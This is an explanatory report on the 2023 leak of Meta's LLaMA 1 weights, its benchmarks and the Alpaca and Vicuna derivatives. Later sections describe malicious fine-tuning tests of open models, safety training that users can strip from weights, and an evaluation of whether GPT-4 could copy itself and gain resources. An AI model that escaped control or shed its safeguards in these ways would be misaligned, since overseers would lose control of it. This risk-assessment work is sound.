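# The leaked LLaMA 1 weights and the models built on them, 2023 to early 2024

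## What LLaMA was and how its weights leaked

LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) is a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, but about a week later an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download it. Over the following months, university groups, companies and hobbyists used the files to build chat assistants, medical question-answering systems and other tools. People often call the original LLaMA 1 to distinguish it from Meta's later models, which have almost the same name. Llama 2, released in July 2023 under a licence that allowed many commercial uses, came from a new training run on more data, so models built on it contain nothing from the leaked files.

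### Weights, base models and tuning

The leaked files contained LLaMA's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers a language model learns in training. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The weights start out random. During training the developer runs text through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that really came next a little more probable. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights. The program that runs them is short, and Meta published it under an open-source licence. Anyone with both could run LLaMA on their own machine and change it. OpenAI kept the weights of its newest models on its own servers, so its customers could only send text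 and get text back.

LLaMA was a base model, meaning that Meta had trained it only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Given the question "What is the theory of relativity?", a base model may well continue with "What is the speed of light?" and then a third question, because such questions often appear on the web in lists, such as exam sheets. That continuation is a reasonable prediction but useless as a reply. A model tuned to follow requests would explain relativity instead. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who writes online as shawwn (2023), told a reporter on 6 March that LLaMA was "a completion engine", and that one had to type "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let the model finish the sentence. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reproduced the output one user got by asking directly about the meaning of life.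 It began with happiness and living in the moment, and two sentences later it included "I'm not really a party girl."

The remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a much smaller dataset. In instruction tuning, the dataset consists of requests paired with good answers, and after training on enough of these pairs, an answer becomes the most likely continuation of a question. People can write the answers, which is slow and expensive, or a developer can send the requests to a stronger model and train on its answers. The stronger model is called the teacher model, and in 2023 it was usually one of OpenAI's. In this report, a derivative is any model made by changing LLaMA's weights or adding trained parts to them.

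The relativity prompt also shows why it is hard to measure what tuning adds. Rewording the prompt can get the explanation from the base model without changing its weights, so some of the apparent gain from tuning was already there, and a comparison that uses bare questions for the base model will overstate the gain. Software settings can also make the base model look worse than it is. In the first days after the leak, many Twitter users reported that LLaMA's output was poor. shawwn blamed the sampler, the part of the program that picks each token from the computed probabilities. Meta's version had no penalty for repetition, and he thought its temperature, which governs how often the program picks a less probable token, was too high. With other settings, he found the model "very close" to DaVinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, though this was one enthusiast's impression, based largely on prompts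 about Star Trek. In *llama-dl*, shawwn relayed a comment from another user who also blamed the settings but had got the best results by raising the temperature. Both thought the model could do better than its default settings suggested.

### Four sizes, trained for longer than usual

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanied the release, described four models, each named for its rounded number of parameters in billions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's figures.

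| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size at two bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 13 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 26 GB |
| 33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 65 GB |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 130 GB |

The 33B model appears in the download files, and in the names of many derivatives, as 30B. It is the same model.

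All the training text came from sources that anyone could obtain. Web pages from the Common Crawl archive made up 67% of the training mixture, and C4, a differently filtered set of pages from the same archive, made up another 15%. Public code from GitHub, Wikipedia in 20 languages, and books supplied 4.5% each, scientific papers 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. Shawn Presser, who would soon distribute the weights, had compiled Books3, one of the two book collections. Because Meta used public data, outsiders could try to assemble the same mixture and train a copy from scratch, as some later did.

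Training took 82,432 GPU-hours for the 7B model and 1,022,362 for the 65B model. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, here an Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory. The 65B figure is consistent with the speed Touvron and colleagues reported, 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 processors, or about 21 days for 1.4 trillion tokens. At roughly $2 an hour, the price shawwn quoted for an A100 in March 2023, the final run would have cost about $2 million for the 65B model and about $165,000 for the 7B model. People who downloaded the weights avoided these costs, as well as those of salaries, data preparation and failed attempts, which the estimates exclude.

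LLaMA's design was unusual in how long Meta trained the small models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had worked out how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training computation. Their recommendation amounts to about 20 tokens per parameter, or 200 billion tokens for a model of 10 billion parameters. Meta trained LLaMA 65B at almost exactly that ratio, but trained the 7B model on more than seven times as many tokens as the ratio implies. Touvron and colleagues found that the 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

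A developer trains a model only once, but its users need computation every time they run it, and enough memory to hold its weights. By a common approximation, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, and running the finished model takes two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. With the computation that went into LLaMA 7B, the 20-to-1 rule would have produced a model of about 18 billion parameters trained on some 370 billion tokens. That model would probably have scored somewhat better, but it would have needed 36 GB for its weights instead of 13, and nearly three times the computation for every word. For a person with one graphics card and no training bill to pay, the smaller model is the better choice. It also takes less computation to fine-tune, because the work of further training grows with the number of parameters.

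Meta intended this, at least for running the models. Touvron and colleagues wrote that the 13B model ran on a single V100, an Nvidia data-centre processor that was already several years old, and that it did better than GPT-3 on most benchmarks. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and would need 350 GB at two bytes each. They presented this as a way to "democratize the access and study" of such models. The low hardware requirement also made the files unusually useful to people Meta had not approved.

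### The release and its gate

Meta released LLaMA through gated access, giving the weights only to applicants it approved. Its announcement, quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, said it would decide "on a case-by-case basis" whether to grant access to academic researchers, people affiliated with government, civil society and academia, and industrial research laboratories. The licence allowed only non-commercial research use, which Meta said was meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Recipients had no right to pass the weights on, which later caused problems for developers who wanted to publish derivative models containing Meta's weights.

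According to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* code repository, an applicant filled in a Google form and, once approved, received an email with a signed web address to paste into a short script that downloaded the files. It is uncertain how closely Meta examined the forms. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cited numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta gave access without much questioning, but these are weak evidence. In June 2023, United States senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive that the company's vetting and safeguards appeared to have been minimal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Stricter vetting would have made a leak less likely but could not have ruled it out, because every approved applicant ended up with a complete copy and the technical means to share it.

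### The torrent of 3 March

A link to the weights appeared on 4chan, usually dated to Friday 3 March. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* gives that date, while Analytics India Magazine dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time, and adds that a user called "llamanon" made it in a thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. The link led to a torrent, a way of sharing files without keeping them on a central server. Each person who downloads the files also sends pieces to others, and anyone with a short string of characters, called a magnet link, can find the group and join.

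The same day, somebody opened a pull request (a public proposal to change a project's files) on Meta's LLaMA repository on GitHub to add the magnet link beside the address of the application form. It was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". A second pull request offered a torrent with an alternative set of the weights, and on 4 March a third offered links to copies on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

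Reports differ on what the first torrent held. Analytics India Magazine says it held only the 7B and 65B models, while the news item *Runaway LLaMA* says it held the entire package. The best evidence comes from shawwn, whose notes from early March list all four sizes, totaling 235,164,838,073 bytes. This fits the expected size of about 235 billion bytes for the four models at two bytes per weight. He also found that his files matched those in the torrent then circulating, since his computer could start supplying them to other users immediately. All four sizes had therefore leaked by 4 March. But several torrents were circulating by that time, so this doesn't prove that the first post was complete.

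The question matters little in practice, because a mistake by the leaker made the rest available. The torrent included the download script, which still contained the leaker's personal signed address. While waiting for a transfer that would have taken more than 16 hours, shawwn looked through the pieces that had already arrived, found that the address still worked, and published it. For a couple of hours, anyone could download every size of LLaMA directly from Meta's servers, until Meta shut the address off. By his account, shawwn spent 90 minutes copying everything to a commercial storage service that charges nothing for downloads. He guessed that thousands of people used the copy, but he had no count. He also inferred from the signed address that the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the applicant.

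### Meta's response and the limits of takedowns

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Fortune, 8 March 2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices.

Meanwhile, Meta tried to remove copies from public websites. From 6 March it sent requests to Hugging Face, which took down the copies that the pull request had linked to. According to a post by a staff member, osanseviero, in *Legal issue(s)*, one of these requests cited "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties", amounting to copyright infringement or improper use. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against llama-dl, the repository in which shawwn had published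 his script for downloading the weights, which were stored elsewhere. The contractor stated that most or all of the repository's copies infringed to the same extent, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. This was the larger of Meta's known actions, and it came 17 days after the leak.

A takedown notice can make a hosting company delete a file, but a torrent has no such host and is kept available by private individuals in many countries. Downloaded copies of LLaMA ran offline without a licence check, so Meta could not disable them or find out who had them. The 7B model, at 13 GB, fits on a cheap memory stick.

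Users also converted the weights for other software and compressed them to save memory. Converted files no longer match the originals byte for byte, so a search for exact duplicates would miss them. According to *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* by cedrickchee (2023), there was a torrent of converted weights by 9 March and a replacement for an earlier torrent of compressed weights by 11 March. The guide also directed readers to converted weights on Hugging Face, days after Meta's first requests to that site. Another Hugging Face page, Neko-Institute-of-Science's *LLaMA-7B-HF*, hosted the 7B model and offered a torrent of all the sizes, labelled 4 April. The takedowns probably made LLaMA harder for casual visitors to find, but they did not affect the copies people already had. In their letter, the two senators concluded that such models, once public,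 "will always be available to bad actors" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023).

The leak's effect is a separate question, because approved researchers had the same files and could build on them too. In the first week of March, nobody knew what they or the people using leaked copies would achieve. CyberScoop thought that fine-tuning LLaMA for harmful tasks would take a fair amount of technical skill. shawwn thought it likely that somebody would turn it into a private equivalent of ChatGPT "within two years at most". Both were guesses about how far models built on these weights would exceed Meta's own test results, and how quickly.

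## What Meta tested before the release

Touvron and colleagues tested LLaMA on 20 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Measuring how much somebody else improved the model means subtracting one of these scores from a later one. On several benchmarks, Meta published two or more quite different scores for the same weights, so the measured improvement can be large or small depending on which score is used.

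### Knowledge, mathematics and code

Four benchmarks matter most here because the developers of later models often used them too. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to virology. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. GSM8K has math word problems at roughly middle-school level, and MATH has 12,000 middle and high school problems, most of them much harder. HumanEval gives the model the first lines of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and the tester runs the result against a set of checks.

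The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right. For HumanEval, this is pass@1, the share of problems where a single attempt passes the checks. PaLM, a Google model with eight times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA, is included for comparison.

| Benchmark | LLaMA 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (five-shot) | 35.1 | 46.9 | 57.8 | 63.4 | 69.3 |
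| GSM8K | 11.0 | 17.8 | 35.6 | 50.9 | 56.5 |
| MATH | 2.9 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 8.8 |
| HumanEval (pass@1) | 10.5 | 15.8 | 21.7 | 23.7 | 26.2 |

Five-shot means the prompt began with five solved examples. On MMLU, the 7B model scored only ten points above guessing, while the 13B model beat GPT-3, which scored 43.9. Size made the most difference in mathematics, where the 65B model solved more than four times as many GSM8K problems as the 7B. A derivative's score therefore means little unless the reader knows the size of its base model.

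Touvron and colleagues scored LLaMA on multiple-choice tests by calculating the probability it assigned to each offered answer and taking the most probable one, rather than having it write a reply. This suits a base model, which may not answer a question given on its own. Because the method doesn't measure how well a model writes replies, tuning can make a base model a far more useful assistant while barely changing its score on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU.

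### Signs of untapped ability

Touvron and colleagues included a small experiment with instruction tuning. They trained the 65B model on instructions that Chung and colleagues at Google had used in 2022, and called the result LLaMA-I. It scored 68.9 on MMLU, 5.5 points above the base model. Among the MMLU subjects, the score rose from 57 to 72 in business ethics and from 72.4 to 81.6 in astronomy, but fell from 34 to 31 in abstract algebra. Tuning was not the focus of their paper, and they tried it only once, with an existing method, so there was no reason to think that 68.9 was the most it could achieve.

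A second sign was that the model's mathematics scores could be raised without further training. For each GSM8K problem, the researchers had the model write 100 solutions and took the most common final answer, a method called majority voting. This raised the 65B model's score from 50.9 to 69.7. On MATH, with 256 solutions per problem, its score rose from 10.6 to 20.5. Voting helps because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to scatter over many different ones. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, so anyone with the weights could use it, though generating 100 solutions takes about 100 times the computation of generating one. With voting, the 33B model scored 53.1 on GSM8K, higher than the 65B model without voting.

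Allowing more attempts raised scores most in coding. The 65B model solved 23.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 79.3% with a hundred, where a problem counted as solved if at least one of the hundred programs passed. Even the 7B model solved 36.5% with a hundred attempts.

These hundred-attempt scores overstate what a user could get from the model. If the model has a 3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that a hundred independent attempts all fail is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so the problem has about a 95% chance of counting as solved. The benchmark uses prepared checks to pick out the program that works, but a user without such checks would have to find it by hand. The hundred attempts also used a higher temperature than the single attempt (0.8 instead of 0.1), which makes the programs more varied, so the two scores differ in more than the number of attempts.

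A user who can test programs automatically gets some of the benefit of generating many of them. The pass@100 result also suggested that fine-tuning might help, because LLaMA could already produce a correct program now and then for most of the problems, and training might make it do so more often. The result didn't show how much more often.

The results that Meta quoted for other companies' models gave a better idea of how much further training could improve a model. Google had trained PaLM on another 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and mathematical web pages to make Minerva. At 62 billion parameters, close to the size of the largest LLaMA, this raised the MATH score from 4.4 to 27.6 and the GSM8K score from 33.0 to 52.4. Fine-tuning on code had raised the largest PaLM's HumanEval score from 26.2 to 36. Touvron and colleagues mentioned this result but wrote that fine-tuning LLaMA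 on code was beyond the scope of their paper. At the training speed they reported for the 65B model, and at $2 per GPU-hour, 38.5 billion tokens of further training would cost about $56,000, a lot for a hobbyist but not for a company or a well-funded laboratory.

### Where to start counting

Imagine a derivative of LLaMA 65B that scores 72 on three of these benchmarks, with one attempt per question. Its developer could report very different amounts of progress:

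| Benchmark | Gain over the base model's standard score | Gain over Meta's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 8.6 | 3.1 (LLaMA-I) |
| GSM8K | 21.1 | 2.3 (majority of 100) |
| HumanEval | 48.3 | −7.3 (any of 100) |

The middle column compares the derivative with the base model using the same prompt and number of attempts, which shows what the developer's training did. A different calculation shows how far the derivative went beyond what Meta knew its model could do. Meta knew about LLaMA-I and majority voting, and ordinary people could use both, so the fair starting points are 68.9 for MMLU and 69.7 for GSM8K. For HumanEval, 23.7 is a better starting point, because most users have no way of picking the one good program out of a hundred.

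Even then, the scores don't measure how much computation each result took. A derivative that solves 70% of GSM8K at the first attempt only equals Meta's voting result, but it uses about a hundredth of the computation, a large practical improvement.

As with the relativity question, a better prompt alone can raise the base model's score. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, the 65B model scored 23.8% with no examples in the prompt and 39.9% with 64. Part of that difference probably comes from the scoring rule, which required an exact match with a listed answer, so seeing the expected format helped the model.

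Meta published no instruction-tuned results for the three smaller models, so readers can only compare a derivative of the 7B or 13B model with the base scores. Part of the reported gain is probably the kind Meta got from a single attempt at instruction-tuning the 65B model.

### The tests for harmful output

Touvron and colleagues also ran four tests for toxic, biased or false text, mostly concentrating on the 65B model.

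RealToxicityPrompts consists of about 100,000 openings for the model to continue. An outside service, Perspective API, rated each continuation from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). The three smaller models averaged between 0.104 and 0.107, and the 65B model averaged 0.128. When the prompt included an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, the smaller models' averages fell, but the 65B model's rose to 0.141. Touvron and colleagues considered the scores comparable to published ones, such as 0.087 for DeepMind's Chinchilla, but warned that the methods differed.

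CrowS-Pairs pairs a sentence that expresses a stereotype with a version that doesn't, and measures how often the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability. A model with no overall preference would score 50%. LLaMA 65B scored 66.6%, slightly better than GPT-3 (67.2%) and OPT, an earlier Meta model (69.5%). LLaMA did worse than both on religion, at 79.0%.

WinoGender tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to, for example when a nurse tells a patient that "his shift" is about to end. The 65B model was right 77.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 63.3% when the pronoun was "his" and most people in the occupation were women, so it was evidently relying on gender stereotypes about jobs.

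TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. The 65B model gave truthful and informative answers to 53% of them, compared with 29% for the 7B model and 25% for GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues concluded that LLaMA was still likely to make things up.

The LLaMA paper acknowledges that "these evaluations are not sufficient to fully understand the risks" of the models. All four tests concern what an unmodified model writes when nobody is trying to make it dangerous. They are useful to a company worried about its chatbot insulting customers, but they reveal very little about what someone could do with the weights to cause harm.

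### What Meta did not report

The LLaMA paper reports no test of whether the model could help somebody attack computer systems or make a biological weapon. The closest results are from two subjects in the MMLU benchmark, where LLaMA-I correctly answered 79% of the computer security questions and 58% of the virology questions. Exam questions measure textbook knowledge, and a model can do well on them without being able to guide anyone through a practical task.

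Touvron and colleagues did not report how LLaMA behaved when deliberately trained to be harmful. They described only one tuned version, LLaMA-I, and reported its MMLU results and some samples of its writing, but no toxicity, bias or truthfulness scores. In one sample, a user asks for a conversation between the sun and Pluto, and Pluto swears at the sun.

Yet Meta expected people to modify the model. In its announcement of 24 February, Meta (2023) described foundation models (another name for base models) as "ideal for fine-tuning for a variety of tasks". It also told users not to build LLaMA into applications without further evaluating the risks, which left whoever modified the model to test the new version. A university group might follow that advice, but someone who had downloaded the torrent to generate spam had no reason to.

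Misuse tests would probably have found little. A model that failed three out of four short programming exercises at the first attempt would not have helped a competent hacker much. But this is a guess based on general benchmarks, and Meta published nothing that would let a reader check it.

Such tests were possible at the time. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, in fields including cybersecurity and biological risk, according to OpenAI's system card. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, assessed whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective. The center did not fine-tune the model for the task. That omission was easier to defend for GPT-4 than it would have been for LLaMA, because outsiders did not have GPT-4's weights.

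### How developers test open models now

Before OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out what an attacker could turn them into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) called their method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them with web browsing and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

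The resulting models did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger precautions. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what was possible in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

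OpenAI had better training tools than most attackers, so its result was probably a reasonable upper estimate for the two fields at the time. It is less reliable as a forecast, since outsiders can keep working on the same weights for years with newer methods and data. The comparison with other open models has a further weakness, because each release raises the baseline OpenAI uses to judge the next. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI was measuring against a moving target without outside oversight. They added that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

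Meta's practice has changed since LLaMA, though not in the same way as OpenAI's. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Meta launched Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. The open model has 30 billion parameters and runs on a good home computer. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, rates the risk as "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control. Only the rating for chemical and biological weapons rests on tests of Glimmer itself. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the card, gives the complete results. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, for instance, Glimmer scored 37.0%, between two open models of similar size (33.7% and 43.5%) and below Kimi K3, a much larger one (48.0%). Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible.

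Meta inferred the other two ratings from Muse Spark 1.0, a larger model that had already received the same ratings. Glimmer is generally weaker, so Meta assumed that it could be no more dangerous. This argument is reasonable for the two models as Meta built them but weaker for versions that other people make, because anyone may retrain Glimmer, while Meta had kept the weights of Muse Spark 1.0 to itself. A small model with specialized training in one field can outperform a larger general model in that field. For example, Minerva with 62 billion parameters scored three times as high on the MATH benchmark as PaLM with 540 billion. The card mentions no test of a deliberately fine-tuned Glimmer, although it lists fine-tuning among the purposes for which Meta was supplying the full weights. For its methods, it refers readers to the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which Meta wrote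 for the larger model.

When Meta released a much bigger open model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October 2026, it said it had given the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). Safety training makes a model refuse harmful requests, but a person with the weights can undo it. Özcan and colleagues noted that after the release of gpt-oss, users published hundreds of versions without the safeguards.

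## How Alpaca and Vicuna turned LLaMA into an assistant

In the first week of March 2023, shawwn guessed that somebody would turn LLaMA into a private equivalent of ChatGPT within two years. The first serious attempt appeared on 13 March, ten days after the leak. *Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University, presented a version of LLaMA 7B that followed requests, and put the cost at less than $600. On 30 March, a group of developers from five universities, working under the name LMSYS, released Vicuna, a 13B model that could hold a conversation. *Vicuna* (2023) put the training cost at about $300. Both teams used instruction tuning, which OpenAI and Google had already applied to their own models.

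### The procedure

A developer first chooses a base model, whose size largely determines the cost of training. Training takes far more memory than running a model because the program stores several extra numbers for each weight to work out how to adjust it. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight, or 107 GB for the 7B model. A single 80 GB A100 can't hold that much, and the Alpaca and Vicuna teams each spread the work over eight A100s.

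Next, the developer needs thousands of requests with answers. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) got nearly all of theirs from a language model. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with one example answer. Then they showed GPT-3 eight requests at a time, six of their own and two that GPT-3 had written earlier, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then supplied any text a request referred to, such as a sentence to correct, and wrote the answer. A program threw out requests that overlapped too much with existing ones, and those containing words such as "image" or "graph", which usually meant a task a text model couldn't do. This produced 52,445 requests and 82,439 examples.

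One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found only 58% of the answers correct and acceptable. Training GPT-3 on the examples still raised its score for overlap with the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, on 119 kinds of task that it had not trained on. An OpenAI model that had learned from human-written answers scored 40.8. GPT-3 had written the examples itself, so it can't have learned many new facts from them. Most of the gain must have come from abilities it already had but did not use when simply asked.

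The teams working on LLaMA took their answers from a stronger model instead. Wang and colleagues had also tried having all the answers rewritten by text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, and the model trained on them did 10% better. Adding more examples helped much less, with almost no gain after about 16,000 requests.

The developer then puts every example into a fixed format, with one marker at the start of each user turn and another at the start of each assistant turn. Each reply usually finishes with an end marker, so that the model learns to stop. Untuned GPT-3 often ran on with irrelevant or repetitive text.

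### Training on the answers only

As in Meta's original training, each adjustment of the weights is meant to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. For a base model every token counts towards the loss, but in instruction tuning usually only the answer does:

L(θ) = −(1/M) Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the whole example, request and answer together. The expression p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) is the probability the model assigns to the token at position t, given all the tokens before it. The mask mₜ is 1 if that token belongs to an answer and 0 otherwise. The sum Σ runs over all positions, and M is the number of answer tokens, so L is an average per answer token. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the minus sign makes L zero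 or positive, and training should make it smaller.

Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. With natural logarithms, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.46. The loss doesn't include the probabilities of the request's tokens, but the request still affects it, because the probability of each answer token depends on everything before it.

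Without the mask, some of the training would go into predicting users' requests, which an assistant doesn't need to do. Wang and colleagues gave the request's tokens a weight of zero, and LMSYS computed the loss only on the chatbot's replies. In a conversation with several turns, the mask is 1 for every reply, so the model also trains on answers to follow-up questions.

The developer stops after a few passes through the data because after too many, the model starts to memorize the examples and may get worse at new requests. Wang's team made two passes. The Stanford team made three for Alpaca 7B and five for a 13B version, according to dasarpai's *stanford alpaca*, a summary of the project's notes.

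### Alpaca

The Stanford team reused the 175 hand-written tasks from *Self-Instruct* but sent them to text-davinci-003 and simplified the process. Willison (2023) reproduced their prompt in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. It asks for 20 varied tasks with answers and fills in the first three from the hand-written set. The model then wrote up to 17 more at once, whereas *Self-Instruct* had generated requests and answers in separate steps. The team got 52,000 examples this way for less than $500, about one cent each.

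The prompt also required answers under 100 words. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's and attributed this to text-davinci-003's short outputs, though their word limit probably contributed too.

Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on these examples took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100. In batches of 128, three passes through the examples updated the weights only about 1,200 times. Afterwards, a user could ask the model for an email congratulating new students and get one. The five students on the team judged its answers about as good as those of text-davinci-003.

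### Vicuna

Alpaca was trained on single requests with short answers, but people ask chatbots follow-up questions. LMSYS therefore collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where users published their chats with ChatGPT. The requests came from real people, who tended to share the answers they liked, which filtered out some of the poor ones. LMSYS converted the web pages back to text, removed some unsuitable conversations and split long ones. It estimated that the dataset was 40 times the size of Alpaca's. That must refer to the amount of text, since the dataset had only about a third more examples.

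The conversations could also contain personal information, and their copyright status was unclear. LMSYS released its code and the model but had no plan to release the dataset, so outsiders could repeat Alpaca's training exactly but not Vicuna's.

LMSYS also raised the maximum length of a training example from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048 so that the model could learn from long exchanges. This needed much more memory, so the team used two techniques to reduce it. Gradient checkpointing discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. Flash attention compares tokens in small blocks and never stores the full table of results.

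The training took one day on eight A100s. At ordinary prices the 13B model would have cost about $1,000. LMSYS paid about $300 by renting spot instances, spare machines that cloud companies discount but can take back at any time. Its software restarted the training elsewhere after an interruption. The same approach cut the cost of a 7B version from $500 to about $140.

### Koala, GPT4All and Baize

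At least three other teams tuned LLaMA on ChatGPT's output that spring. Koala, a dialogue model from the University of California, Berkeley, was developed in parallel with Vicuna and offered for academic research only. A few weeks later, all seven people credited with Koala were among the eight who criticized the method in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

The company Nomic AI used more than eight times as many training examples as Alpaca. For *GPT4All*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues collected about a million answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, in one week of March. They then discarded more than half, including everything from one large source of prompts that had produced mostly very short, similar answers. That left 437,605 examples. The team made four passes through them with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves LLaMA's own weights unchanged.

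In *Baize*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) avoided the privacy problems of shared chats by having ChatGPT talk to itself. They gave it a question from Quora or Stack Overflow as a topic, and it wrote both the user's and the assistant's lines. This produced 111,500 dialogues for about $100. But when ChatGPT wrote a whole dialogue at once, its answers were short. For version 1.5, the team had it write each answer separately, which made the answers two to four times as long on average. They also began computing the loss only on the assistant's lines. For version 2, Baize wrote four answers to each question, ChatGPT ranked them, and the team trained Baize on the top-ranked answer.

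### What the prices left out

The table compares the tuning runs with Meta's training of the same base models. The GPU-hours for the first three, and all the percentages, are calculated from the developers' figures.

| Model | Training examples | GPU-hours | Share of Meta's GPU-hours | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 52,000 | 24 | 0.03% | under $500 for data, under $100 for training |
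| Vicuna 13B | 70,000 conversations | 192 | 0.14% | $300 for training |
| GPT4All 7B | 437,605 | 64 | 0.08% | $100 for the final run |
| Baize v1 7B | 111,500 dialogues, plus Alpaca's data | 9 | 0.01% | $100 for data |

Meta used 82,432 GPU-hours to train LLaMA 7B and 135,168 to train the 13B model. Alpaca's fine-tuning took about 0.03% of the 7B figure, but even that overstates how much training it received. Its examples had at most 512 tokens each, so three passes covered no more than 80 million tokens, or 0.008% of the trillion in Meta's run. Each token takes about the same amount of computation in both cases, so the Stanford team must have used its GPUs less efficiently than Meta did.

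The reported costs leave out training the base model. At $2 per GPU-hour, training a LLaMA model of Vicuna's size would have cost about $270,000. They also leave out what OpenAI spent to build the teacher model. Stanford paid OpenAI $500 for text from that model, and LMSYS paid OpenAI nothing because ShareGPT's users had already obtained the answers.

The prices also exclude labour. Five doctoral students and three faculty members worked on Alpaca for less than two months, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). One student's monthly stipend would have exceeded the advertised $600. Failed experiments cost money too, and Anand and colleagues were unusually open about this. Repeating their final run would cost $100, but they had spent $800 on processors, including several failed runs, and $500 on OpenAI's service, along with about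 four days of work.

The low figures still apply to someone who already has the weights and wants to change them, but they don't show the full cost of building a chatbot. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's developers, told The Stanford Daily that much of its performance came from LLaMA, and that the base model remained "a key bottleneck".

### Invented facts and copied style

Taori and colleagues published some of Alpaca's mistakes with their announcement. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, Alpaca answered Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city. They said Dodoma had replaced it as the capital in 1974. They did not show LLaMA's answer, so the mistake may have come from the base model. They found that Alpaca hallucinated often, even compared with text-davinci-003.

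The method may encourage this. The teacher was a much larger model and had stored more facts. A 7B model trained on its answers learns to state facts that it hasn't stored, and may keep doing so on new questions. The effect varies, though. Xu and colleagues reported that Vicuna 13B scored 49.8 on TruthfulQA, ten points more than LLaMA 13B, while Alpaca 13B scored about the same as LLaMA. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, and Vicuna had probably learned some of ChatGPT's tendency to correct them. That tendency would not improve its recall of simple facts such as capital cities.

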